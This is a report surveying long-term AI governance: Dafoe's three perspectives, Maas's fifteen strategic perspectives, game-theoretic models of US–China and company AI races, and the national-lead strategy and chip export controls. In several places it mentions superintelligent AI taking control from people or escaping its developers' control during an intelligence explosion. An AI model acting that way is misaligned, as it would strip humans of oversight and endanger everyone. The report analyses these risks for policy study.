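# Schools of thought on the long-term governance of advanced AI

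## What do people disagree about when they disagree about governing advanced AI?

AI governance is the study and shaping of the norms, laws and institutions that determine how people build and use artificial intelligence. The long-term governance of advanced AI is the part of that field concerned with future AI that may match or exceed human abilities. Governments, AI companies, academics and campaign groups make conflicting recommendations. Some want a particular country to build the most advanced systems before its rivals can, some want every country to stop, and others expect ordinary law and gradual adoption to be enough. Much of the conflict comes from different beliefs about the technology and about politics, which people often leave unstated. For example, two experts can argue about a treaty without saying that they disagree about whether rivals would keep it.

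### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human performance in practically every cognitive domain. Both terms describe what a system can do, whereas transformative AI is defined by its effects on society, which must be extreme and practically irreversible, comparable to those of the industrial revolution. A collection of narrow systems could transform an economy even if none of them were an AGI, while an AGI that its owner kept in a laboratory might have no such effect for some time.

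Other writers define these terms differently. The Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, an October 2023 review by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, collects 101 definitions for 69 terms. Some of its definitions of AGI are based on human-level performance over a wide range of tasks, and others on "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". One definition of transformative AI requires a tenfold acceleration in the growth of the world economy, while another requires only significant changes that are hard to reverse. Both terms are also hard to apply. Researchers disagree about which tests would show that a system is an AGI, and people may always say that "real" AGI is close but not yet here. Regulators who wait until AI is clearly transformative may act late, because this may become clear only after AI has spread through the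 economy.

The choice of words has legal consequences. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of "high-performance computers", with an initial threshold of 195 million theoretical operations per second. Chips improved so quickly that officials had to revise the threshold six times within a decade. The Outer Space Treaty of the 1960s banned weapons of mass destruction "in orbit", and the Soviet Union then developed a system that could carry nuclear weapons through space without technically putting them in orbit. Maas uses the term "governance misspecification" for cases like these, where a legal term no longer matches what lawmakers cared about.

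"Long-term" refers to how long a decision's effects last. A rule that a parliament passes this year for current chatbots is part of long-term governance if it shapes what later governments can do about later systems. Many people came to the field through longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in present choices. Someone who rejects that view and cares only about the next thirty years still has to answer most of the same questions.

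### Three pictures of the problem

In *AI Governance* (2020), the political scientist Allan Dafoe described the field as concerned with how humanity can best navigate the transition to a world with advanced AI systems. He then distinguished three perspectives on what those systems will be like. These perspectives lead to quite different ideas of what needs governing.

People who hold the superintelligence perspective worry about an AI agent with cognitive abilities vastly above any human's. Military power and the production of wealth both depend on intelligence, so such an agent could take control away from people altogether. The first task is therefore technical. The system must be safe and aligned, meaning that it acts according to human preferences and values. Dafoe adds two political tasks. One is to manage competition between developers, who have a strong incentive to cut corners on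 safety if they believe the winner will take all. The other, which Dafoe calls constitution design, is to decide who controls the superintelligence if a developer succeeds, and how to share what it produces. Work on one task can make another easier, since a slower race leaves more time for safety work. This perspective is most useful if AI progress comes abruptly, for instance because AI systems rapidly improve themselves.

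The ecology perspective considers a large and varied population of AI systems rather than a single agent. Some of these systems are agents, and others are more like services or corporations. Dafoe cites the economist Robin Hanson, who imagined a world in which machine agents had displaced humans economically without a superintelligence ever taking over. Dafoe also cites the engineer Eric Drexler, who expects many AI services, each superhuman in a narrow field, and thinks they would be easier to build safely than a single general agent. From this perspective, the problem is how competition affects these systems and the people living among them. Under what Dafoe calls "value erosion," competitors have a reason to sacrifice any human value, such as privacy or relative equality, that lowers their performance.

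Dafoe's remaining perspective, which he finds closest to the views of most economists and policy analysts, treats AI as a general-purpose technology, like steam power, electricity or computers. It does not depend on AI being smarter than a person. Fairly mundane AI could lower labour's share of income, make surveillance and repression cheaper, concentrate markets in a few firms, or make nuclear forces easier to find and so deterrence less stable. Dafoe calls these dangers structural risks, as opposed to accidents and misuse, and illustrates them with the combustion engine. It contributed to urban sprawl, blitzkrieg and climate change, and it is hard to name anyone whose greater caution would have prevented any of these.

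The choice between these pictures matters because it affects where effort should go. Someone who expects a superintelligence soon should concentrate on the culture and safety expertise of the few organisations likely to build it. Someone who expects an ecology or a general-purpose technology has to spread the effort over many more institutions, because the opportunities to reduce risk are also spread out. Dafoe thinks that the three pictures are compatible and that uncertainty between them calls for a broad portfolio of work. He also doubts the value of detailed blueprints, and predicts that any plan for the international control of AI written many years ahead is almost guaranteed to fail, though he believes that planners learn a good deal from the attempt. These are the judgements of one experienced researcher, and his essay contains no test for deciding which picture is right.

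Knowing which picture of advanced AI is right is not enough to decide what to do, because the decision also depends on beliefs about politics. Two people may both fear superintelligence, yet one may conclude that a responsible country must build it first and the other that nobody should be allowed to build it.

### Fifteen pieces of advice

*Strategic Perspectives on Transformative AI Governance* (Maas, 2022) instead sorts the field by what each perspective recommends. It lists fifteen perspectives, each with a slogan that Maas calls oversimplified. The table paraphrases them.

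| Perspective | What it recommends |
|---|---|
| Exploratory | Do research first, because nobody knows enough yet to act safely |
| Pivotal engineering | Prepare to align the first AGI at the only attempt, then carry out a decisive act that reduces the risk from any unsafe systems |
| Prosaic engineering | Improve alignment tools on existing systems, spread them, and press AI companies to reduce risk |
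| Partisan | Choose a champion and help it to build advanced AI first, safely or in the service of good values |
| Coalitional | Set up a joint programme, to avoid races and share benefits |
| Anticipatory | Make policies now that expressly address future transformative AI |
| Path-setting | Regulate today's AI in ways that set good precedents |
| Adaptation-enabling | Keep new institutions flexible, so that they can change when AI does |
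| Network-building | Build a community of talented people who can advise decision-makers at the critical time |
| Environment-shaping | Improve institutions, norms and cooperation generally, so that later decisions go better |
| Containing | Coordinate to delay AGI or to make sure that nobody builds it |
| System-changing | Change the world fundamentally first, as a precondition of any good outcome |
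| Sceptical | Wait and see, because transformative AI is impossible, the long term should not take priority, or nobody can reliably shape it |
| Prioritarian | Work on other existential risks, which are more certain or more pressing |
| "Perspective X" | Something that Maas had not thought of |

The table includes the two engineering rows because many people in the field regard the technical problem as the main one. Pivotal engineers expect that problem to arrive as something like a single decisive test, while prosaic engineers expect methods that work on current systems to carry over to later ones if people keep refining them. The sceptical row groups people with little in common, since a person can think transformative AI is likely and still doubt that anyone can steer it.

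Maas proposed analyzing every perspective in the same way. The analysis starts with the perspective's technical assumptions, such as how soon transformative AI will arrive and how hard alignment will be. It then covers political assumptions about who will build the systems and which laws or agreements could work. These assumptions support a theory of victory, which is an account of how the recommended actions lead to a lasting good outcome. One then derives intermediate goals and near-term actions from that account. Maas also wanted to record each perspective's internal tensions, the historical analogies its holders rely on, and the cases that count against those analogies.

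His method would break down the Partisan row roughly as follows, though he published no such breakdown himself. Technically, Partisans assume that whoever builds AGI first gains a large advantage and that a careful developer can make the system safe in time. Politically, they assume that rivals will not agree to hold back, or will cheat if they do agree. Victory then depends on the champion's lead, so the near-term task is to lengthen it. If rivals could instead strike a bargain and keep it, the Coalitional programme would become more attractive than the Partisan one, even if the technical assumptions stayed the same.

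We can infer a good deal about a person's beliefs from their strategy, but two people with the same general outlook can still favor different strategies. Maas had also placed the perspectives on a grid according to how optimistic they are about technology and about governance. A reader replied that the grid seemed to derive a strategy from a pair of attitudes, although several strategies can fit the same pair and singling out a best one would take many more dimensions. Maas accepted that the format had drawbacks.

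The full report seems never to have come out. Maas's online sequence, *Strategic Perspectives on Long-term AI Governance*, was meant to cover all fifteen perspectives but stopped after two posts. When a reader asked about the rest, he said it would probably be a long report, which was then still in draft. The publications he announced on the same forum in autumn 2023 were literature reviews of institutions, metaphors, concepts and proposals. One of them reused his definition of a perspective under the name "strategic approach" but did not include the fifteen perspectives. The published work therefore offers a list of slogans and a good method, and readers who want the assumptions behind a perspective have to look for them in the writings of people who hold it.

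### Positions or levers?

The most important objection came in the replies to Maas's first post. One reader identified with ten of the perspectives and saw no need to choose among them. This reader argued that there are many ways to make the future go better, including better alignment, better institutions, more influence and slower progress, and that people "should more or less do all of these", adapting as opportunities arise. When another reader asked whether they all deserved equal weight, the first replied that of course they did not, but that dividing a budget unequally among useful activities does not amount to adopting a perspective.

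Maas conceded that people can combine perspectives, and he thought a portfolio was probably preferable while so much remains uncertain. But he gave two reasons why people still have to choose between approaches. First, someone who becomes more confident about a particular scenario will no longer find every approach equally worthwhile. Second, some approaches interfere with one another. Anticipatory work means talking openly to policymakers about AGI, which some advocates of path-setting, network-building or pivotal engineering would rather avoid. Partisans may tie the whole community to one actor, which makes it harder for that community to broker a coalition.

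His own preferences show how the two ideas fit together, since even a portfolio sometimes requires dropping some activities for others. By default, he favoured a mix of research, prosaic engineering, path-setting, flexible institutions, network-building and general improvements in decision-making. He would switch to anticipatory policy and pivotal engineering if timelines were extremely short and the chances of alignment reasonably good. If alignment looked extremely unlikely to succeed, he would switch to containment.

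Later work supports a middle position. *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, a report by Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, compares nine "strategic visions" by how far they would prevent takeover by misaligned AI, wars that grow out of competition over AI, and the concentration of power in a small group. Better cybersecurity at AI companies looks desirable on almost all nine, but a larger American lead over China does not, because it loses value on any vision that relies on a balance of power between states. Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that their ratings are subjective, but the contrast holds without them. Better security is compatible with most plans for governing AI. A government that commits itself to outrunning its rivals, however, becomes a less credible partner in a joint project, and splitting the budget between the two strategies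 would not fix that.

*Advanced AI governance* (Maas 2023) distinguishes three goals for the field. Strategic clarity means having a well-grounded theory of how to bring about change, detailed enough to prioritize actions. Strategic consensus means that almost everyone in a community shares the same theory. Strategic coherence requires only that groups' actions do not counter or erode one another, even if their theories differ. Maas doubts that consensus is always necessary or even desirable, since a portfolio of actors with different views may do better. Consensus has also been scarce. In *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*, a grant-maker at Open Philanthropy judged it harder to reach in this field than in biosecurity, and thought there might be less of it on some basic questions than a few years earlier. The levers objection is persuasive where coherence is easy to achieve, but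 less so where one group's success would wreck another's plan, because someone then has to choose between them.

### Eight schools and three assumptions

There is no agreed number of categories. *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* (Martin et al.) uses three strategies, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit research group, uses four scenarios. A division into eight schools keeps the main political disagreements separate and includes views that have become prominent since 2022. A school here is a loose cluster of views that share assumptions about AI and politics and therefore lead to similar recommendations. One person may belong to several schools.

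- The national-lead school wants one state or alliance to reach advanced AI first and to use its lead for safety and security, which is the Partisan perspective with a state as the champion.
- The deterrence school holds that rival states can restrain each other by threatening to disable any project that seeks dominance, an idea for which Maas has no row.
- The joint-project school wants several states to develop the most advanced AI together and to share control and benefits, as in the Coalitional row.
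- The halt school, which corresponds to Containing, wants the world to stop developing superintelligence until someone can show that it is safe.
- The pacing school wants leading developers and governments to slow work on the most capable systems together without stopping it, and it too lacks a row of its own, although Containing mentions delay.
- The resilience school expects society to adapt through defences, ordinary law and gradual adoption, without controlling who develops AI; it shares some doubts with the Sceptical row but does not simply advise waiting.
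- The structural school locates the main danger in the way AI changes incentives and the distribution of power, even if no system goes wrong, and its nearest relatives on the map are System-changing and Environment-shaping.
- The institution-building school treats laws and institutions made for today's AI as the foundation for governing later systems, which is Path-setting with elements of the Anticipatory and Adaptation-enabling rows.

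Several of Maas's rows don't correspond to any school. Exploratory research and network-building prepare people to choose an approach but don't favor one, and the Prioritarian works on a different subject instead. This report treats the engineering perspectives as assumptions, because almost every school's plan would change if alignment turned out to be easy.

Three political assumptions divide the schools more sharply than their attitudes to technology do. One is about competition. If states and companies will race whatever their rivals do, the case for a national lead is strong and the case for pacing is weak. If each would hold back as long as it could trust the others to do the same, the schools that rely on agreements have the stronger case.

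Whether parties to an agreement can rely on each other depends on verification, which means checking that the others are keeping it. A halt needs a great deal of verification, since one hidden project could defeat its purpose. Deterrence involves no treaty, but each side must still see what the other is building to know when to carry out its threat. The resilience school needs the least verification, because its defences are supposed to work whoever develops the technology.

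Path dependence is the tendency of early choices to make some later choices much easier or harder than others. Institution-builders rely on it because they expect a regulator that gains experience with today's models to be better prepared for their successors. When path dependence is strong enough, it becomes lock-in, where people can no longer practically change an arrangement. Starting early could then leave later governments with rules that don't suit the AI systems they have to govern. Advocates of a national lead face a similar problem, because a country whose lead lets it make the world safe may also be able to decide, for a very long time, who governs.

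## Does competition make racing the rational choice?

People who want their own country to reach advanced AI first often concede that a race is dangerous but argue that stopping would be worse, because a rival would carry on and win. One way to test this claim about incentives is game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A game consists of players, their options, and the payoff each player gets from every combination of options. An outcome is stable if no player could do better by changing only their own choice.

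### Two games

Most of the argument is about which of two games better describes competition in AI. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In a trust game, sometimes called a stag hunt, each player prefers to cooperate if the other cooperates and to defect if the other defects.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post by a philosophy teacher, uses nuclear weapons as an example of each. Suppose a country loses 1 point by building a bomb and can take 2 from its rival if it has the only one. If neither builds, both get 0. A lone builder gains 1 while its rival loses 2, and if both build, each loses 1. Each country does better by building, whatever the other does, so both build. Using the bombs is a different game. When each side can retaliate, a country that strikes first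 ends up with −2, while restraint on both sides leaves them at 0. But a country whose enemy is going to strike does slightly better by striking too (−4) than by holding back (−5), because its own strike destroys some of the enemy's weapons. So peace and mutual attack are both stable, but both countries prefer peace.

An agreement is harder to make work in a prisoner's dilemma than in a trust game, because each party has an incentive to cheat even if the other complies. The agreement therefore needs penalties large enough to change the payoffs. In a trust game, a party that is confident its partner will comply has no reason to cheat, and the difficulty is creating that confidence.

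Whether a race between two countries is a prisoner's dilemma or a trust game depends on whether a country gains more by racing alone than from mutual restraint. In both games, a mutual race is worse for everyone than mutual restraint, so a mutual race could be disastrous in either. Danger turns a prisoner's dilemma into a trust game only if it makes racing while a rival holds back worse for the racing country than mutual restraint.

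*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) presents the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. States in this model value relative capability above absolute safety, because defeat by a rival is an immediate threat and misalignment a more distant one. A state that pauses alone loses ground, so both do as little alignment work as they can manage. The reasoning is valid, but the conclusion depends mostly on the assumption about what states value, and a government that expected to lose control of its own system would rank safety differently.

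The RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that choose simultaneously between a baseline programme and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. Exactly one of them then develops AGI. Both tend to accelerate if the benefit of being first exceeds the perceived risk of hurrying. If the risk is greater, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) similarly suggests that adding cumulative risks such as misuse and misalignment to the model could create conditions for cooperation.

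### Trading safety for speed

Most later work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works as intended with probability s, the winner's safety level, and otherwise there is a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if another team's does, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e measures the enmity between teams.

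The simplest case is the one in which no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But with n teams it would have won anyway in one case out of n, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely by ε. The gain and the cost balance when s = μ/(en), so the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least as large as en. With μ set to 1, the formula gives these risks:

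| | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Two teams | 50% | 0% |
| Five teams | 80% | 60% |

Knowing more about capabilities increases the risk. With two teams at full enmity and μ = 1, the risk rises from 50% to 67% if each team learns its own capability, or if everyone knows everyone's. A team that discovers it is weak can win only by taking risks. When all the capabilities are public, the leader has to cut corners to stay ahead of a close rival. Adding teams usually increases the risk too, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case the reckless teams are the weak ones, and a weak team seldom wins in a large field.

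Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend reducing enmity and merging teams. They are more cautious about secrecy because it can make trust harder to build. Abraham and colleagues cite a later article, *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024), as an examination of how changes in what rivals know can promote cooperation.

The 2013 model cannot show whether racing is rational, because no team in it can decline to race. Some team always builds the AI, and the teams can choose only how careful to be. At full enmity, the model also assigns a value of 0 to both losing to a rival and causing a disaster, so in that case it doesn't cover a government that would much rather lose than see humanity destroyed.

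### The argument for a trust game

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that racing is self-defeating if two assumptions made by its advocates are true. One is that superintelligence would give the first state to develop it a decisive military advantage. The other is that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with their own survival.

A project that could neutralise a rival's nuclear deterrent gives that rival a reason to attack data centres or chip plants before the project succeeds. Keeping the project secret would be difficult, and if the rival could steal the results instead of attacking, the lead would disappear. The project might also produce a system that nobody controls. A system capable of overwhelming every other military and AI would probably have to improve extremely quickly, which leaves little time to develop methods of control. Even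 a controllable system would give the few people in charge of it a decisive advantage over their fellow citizens, so a democracy that won the race could cease to be a democracy. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into war.

Katzke and Futerman conclude from these dangers that each state would hold back if it believed the other would. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (The argument only works if their table lists the column player's payoff first.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too, which fits their claim that an agreement doesn't need perfect monitoring. But they chose the numbers to illustrate a type of game, and real governments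 might value the outcomes quite differently.

They also give an example in which building is rational. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If it regards the two outcomes as equally bad, it will build. In a trust game, believing that China is racing can be enough to start a race, even if China is not.

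The argument is weakest when it compares a lone racer with mutual restraint. Some of the dangers come from haste, which a country could avoid if its rival had stopped. But the risks of a pre-emptive attack and of concentrated power at home would remain. The argument therefore works best if even an unhurried project is very dangerous. It is weaker for a state that wants dominance for its own sake, because Katzke and Futerman assume that states want security.

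### How bad must a catastrophe be?

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, try to say how costly a catastrophe must be before restraint becomes rational. Their paper is a preprint without peer review, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. In their model, two states each choose to pause, which makes their development completely safe, or to race, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if they win. Four quantities determine the result:

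- The capability gap is the frontrunner's lead over the laggard.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1, and a state whose rival wins safely gets 1 − W.
- The cost of uncontrolled AI, C, falls on both states. It can be larger than 1, which means that the catastrophe is worse than victory is good.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, stands for doubt about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. The larger it is, the less a lead guarantees victory.

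A simplified example, devised for this report, shows how the game depends on C and W, leaving out the gap and the uncertainty. If both states pause or both race, each wins half the time, and a state that races alone always wins. The table shows the payoffs when W = 1, which means that losing is worth nothing.

| Outcome for one state | Payoff | If C = 1 | If C = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
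| It races alone | 0.85 − 0.15C | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| Both race | 0.425 − 0.15C | 0.275 | −0.175 |
| Its rival races alone | −0.15C | −0.15 | −0.60 |

Racing against a pausing rival is better than pausing only if 0.85 − 0.15C is greater than 0.5, so C must be below about 2.33. Below that value the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and above it a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable. The mutual race is stable at every value of C in this example, because a state whose rival is racing faces the 15% risk anyway and gains a chance of winning by racing too. If W is 0.5 instead, a mutual pause is worth 0.75 and the threshold falls to about 0.67. A promise to share the benefits, if rivals believed it, could therefore make a mutual pause stable at much lower values of C.

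A trust game can still be very hard to escape. At C = 4, a state should pause only if it thinks its rival is at least 63% likely to pause too. The required probability falls to 27% at C = 10 and rises to 94% at C = 2.5. Katzke and Futerman are right that a state doesn't need complete confidence, but near the threshold it needs to be almost certain.

In the full model, a state that races is more likely to win but not certain to. Roussel and colleagues find four "strategic worlds" in this model. In Preemption, which includes the prisoner's dilemma, only a mutual race is stable. In Trust, a mutual race and a mutual pause are both stable. In Safe Harmony, both states pause because a catastrophe would do too much harm. In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses while the laggard races to overtake it.

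For two equally capable states with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, their formulas give Preemption when C is below about 1.6, Trust when it is between 1.6 and 8.9, and Safe Harmony when it is higher. Doubling σ lowers the two boundaries to about 0.8 and 2.2, because each side is less sure that a sprint would succeed. If one state has a large lead, so that it would win 88% of the time when both make the same choice, Trust disappears at σ = 0.1. Both states race if C is below about 1.4, and both pause if it is above about 3.6. Between those values, the outcome is Subversion, because the frontrunner will probably win without cutting corners and the laggard can only win by cutting them. This weakens the argument that a comfortable lead gives a country time for safety, since the country behind may use that time to sprint.

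### Testing the assumptions

In this model, the two states' chances of winning always add up to one, so one of them builds superintelligence and gains the winner's advantage even if both "pause". A mutual pause is therefore closer to a slow and careful contest than to a moratorium. In *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, by contrast, nothing happens if both sides pause, and the game becomes a trust game once the chance of doom exceeds V/(V + D), where V is the value of victory and D is the harm from doom. This threshold is 10% if doom is nine times as bad as victory is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

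The harm from losing does not appear in that formula, because a state that pauses along with its rival doesn't lose. People who favour racing often stress how terrible it would be if the other side won. That harm affects which game the states are playing only if restraint leaves a contest that somebody will eventually win. Otherwise, it affects only how confident a state must be that its rival will pause before it does so too. The post also describes a less hopeful possibility. If the gain from winning exceeds the harm from losing, and the chance of doom is low enough, both sides prefer a mutual race to a mutual pause, so neither would want an agreement.

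The 15% risk is open to dispute. Roussel and colleagues base it on expert surveys, in which the median estimate for human extinction is often around 5%. Between 38% and 51% of more than 2,700 researchers saw at least a 10% chance of disasters on that scale. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge considerable uncertainty in these studies. The threshold for C is sensitive to the risk figure. In the simplified example with W = 1, a 5% risk raises the threshold from 2.33 to 9, and a 30% risk lowers it to 0.67. The surveys also estimate the overall chance of disaster, whereas the model depends on how much racing increases that chance. If pausing carried a 10% risk and racing 15%, the threshold would be 8.

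Governments act on the harms they perceive, whether or not those perceptions are accurate. Roussel and colleagues argue that losing control of AI is increasingly perceived as harmful, and they cite open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 Bletchley Declaration by 28 countries and the creation of AI safety institutes. This is evidence that concern has spread, but we can infer little from it about how much a government would give up to avoid a catastrophe. Governments may also see more to gain from winning the race than they did before. Roussel and colleagues mention Alibaba's plan to invest more than 53 billion dollars on the way to superintelligence. A reader of the forum post added that leaders may have personal reasons to hurry, because those who expect superintelligence to cure ageing could die of old age if it is delayed.

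A state's reason to race also depends on how it expects a winning rival to behave. In *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), one state gains a decisive strategic advantage, and its rival does not know beforehand whether that state will exploit it, so the rival has to guess how bad losing would be. A leading state that could credibly show it would not abuse its lead might therefore weaken its rival's reason to race.

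### Companies as players

These models treat each country as a single player with one set of preferences. Roussel and colleagues point out that governments contain many people pursuing their own interests, and that an American administration facing an election may favour short-term gains that hurt the country later. Abraham and colleagues assume that countries guide what their firms do. If countries don't, their companies may still profit from racing even when both governments want to pause.

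*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models companies directly. Two firms each choose how fast to develop their technology, from 0 (a complete stop) to 1, and can change speed at any time. A safety threshold, representing things like alignment research and institutional preparedness, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while both firms' technology stays at or below the threshold. If either firm's technology goes above it, a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits can happen at any moment, and the risk stays the same or grows as the gap widens. The firms care only about profit and ignore any harm to society.

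The outcome depends on how the risk from racing compares with the profit from getting ahead. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it. If the effective risk is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and the firms cannot sustain a joint slowdown. If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and all-out racing is not. Between those values, both racing and pacing are possible. In one example from this middle range, a firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing gets 0.3396 instead of 0.3448. That small loss is enough to keep a purely profit-maximising firm racing. Faster progress on safety makes pacing easier, but a race remains possible even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

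Fudenberg and Koh also consider what happens when firms can hide unreleased models. A firm can then speed up in secret and build a lead before its rival reacts. At intermediate levels of risk, pacing lasts only if the rival reacts soon enough, so they suggest that evaluators working inside the companies could help.

This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information makes a race more dangerous, but the two models differ in timing. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose a level of safety once, so information can only show them how close the race is. In Fudenberg and Koh's later model, firms can respond to a rival's acceleration by accelerating too, so the prospect of being caught gives each firm a reason to keep to the slower pace. Real developers adjust their plans continually, which makes the later model more realistic on this point. It also suggests that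 knowing what a rival is doing encourages restraint more than knowing how capable it is.

### What would have to be measured

Nobody has good measurements of the quantities that determine which game is being played. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) lists four: the value of keeping an agreement, the value of winning a race, the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and the chance that the first state to break the agreement goes on to win. The last could be close to one half if other states notice the breach quickly, and much higher if they don't. Suppose that winning is worth twice as much as keeping the agreement and that losing is worth nothing. A state that broke the agreement with an even chance of winning would then do no better on average than if it had kept it, even before counting the risk of catastrophe.

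Researchers could ask forecasters to estimate the risk from AI separately for a mutual race, a country racing alone, and a careful programme with no close competitor. The difference between the last two estimates bears directly on whether racing alone is better than restraint, and a single overall estimate cannot show it. Researchers would also need to find out what people expect to happen after a pause, because a pause that ends in a winner-takes-all contest is worth much less to the side that expects to lose.

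Leaders' valuations are harder to measure. Public statements about extinction are easy to make, so the better evidence is what governments and companies accept to reduce the risk, such as delays, inspections or lost revenue. Researchers need this evidence for both sides, because even if one government would honour a pause, the pause is unstable if the other would rather race alone.

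## Should one country try to get there first?

In the race models, speed and restraint are alternatives. Members of the national-lead school think a country far enough ahead can have both, because it can race until no rival can threaten it and then slow down to make its systems safe. In nearly all their writings, the country is the United States and the rival is China.

### The case in its advocates' words

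Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the fullest case for trying in a series of essays, *Situational Awareness* (2024). He writes that superintelligence "will give a decisive economic and military advantage" and that China is still in contention. He thinks controlling systems much smarter than people is an unsolved but solvable problem, and he fears that things could easily go wrong during an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly speed up AI research. He therefore thinks a narrow win is not enough, and that a lead of one or two years would be far safer than one or two months.

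In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed an "entente" strategy in which a coalition of democracies would secure its supply chains, build quickly and keep advanced chips from its adversaries. The coalition would then combine military superiority with an offer to share AI's benefits, until even hostile states found it better to accept the offer than to compete. The physicist Max Tegmark reports that others privately call the strategy "crush China", and argues in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that it would damage American security. After the 2025 Paris AI summit, Anthropic still listed the need for democracies to keep the lead among its priorities.

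In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project and "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Trump administration did not go that far, but its AI Action Plan of 2025 has "Winning the Race" in its title and describes victory for the United States and its allies as imperative.

American policy has adopted the first half of Aschenbrenner's plan more clearly than the second, which is to give up part of the lead for safety. The philosopher Leonard Dung, with Matthew Rendall and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, writes in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether a superintelligence would be aligned. In November 2026, VOA, the US-funded broadcaster, quoted Trump as calling the technology "almost completely good" and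 adding that "we have to be careful". He also rejected any "globalist regulation" of it.

### What has to go right

The plan begins with keeping a lead, which a country can lengthen by speeding up its own progress or slowing its rival's. Export controls slow the rival. Developers need many advanced chips to train and run the best models, so a rival that cannot buy them has to make its own or rent time on someone else's. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the best Nvidia chip that Chinese buyers could license that November was the H200, from the company's second tier. On 16 November the US Commerce Department also restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres.

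American officials disagree about whether selling older chips helps China catch up. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has favoured sales, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has taken a harder line. According to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), Trump would accept selling none but pointed out that China would then make its own. Bessent says China has ordered few H200s because it is building its own chip industry, which he thinks is many years behind. If he is right, banning the H200 would have little effect on China today, and the rule on rented chips may matter more. Controls also invite retaliation. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures after the November rules. China had also suspended a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to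 contain chip row* notes that the suspension was about to expire.

A lead in AI is of little use if a rival can steal the technology. Aschenbrenner complains that American laboratories treat security as an afterthought and are handing their secrets to the Chinese Communist Party "on a silver platter". In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) describe five levels of security, the highest of which would withstand a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. They put AI companies at level two or three and doubt that they could reach four or five within a few months. A thief would still need the skill to use and improve the stolen model, and chips to run it on. But a rival can also copy some of a model's abilities without breaking in, by training its own system on the answers the model gives to paying customers.

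The next requirement is that the lead produces a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that the leader can dominate all rivals. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum compare AI progress to a ladder of capability levels. Dominance may take a gap of fifteen rungs, whereas advocates of racing seem to imagine a rung from which a country can dominate even a rival one rung down. A follower can also usually climb faster than a leader because the leader has shown what works. A country also has to turn better AI into better weapons, which takes factories, robots and time. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and his co-authors cite, thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligence. An intelligence explosion might open a wide gap anyway, but it would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its own systems, in which case no country would have the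 advantage.

To address the danger of losing control, Aschenbrenner would "cash in" part of the lead by devoting extra work to alignment. The size of the lead limits how much extra time this allows. Suppose the United States is six months ahead, both countries normally progress at the same speed, and China keeps going. If American developers stop, China catches up in six months. If they work at half speed, China catches up in twelve months, but the Americans make only six months' worth of normal progress in that time. Either way, they can fall only six months behind their normal schedule before they must return to full speed or lose the lead to China. China would catch up sooner if it could steal or imitate American work.

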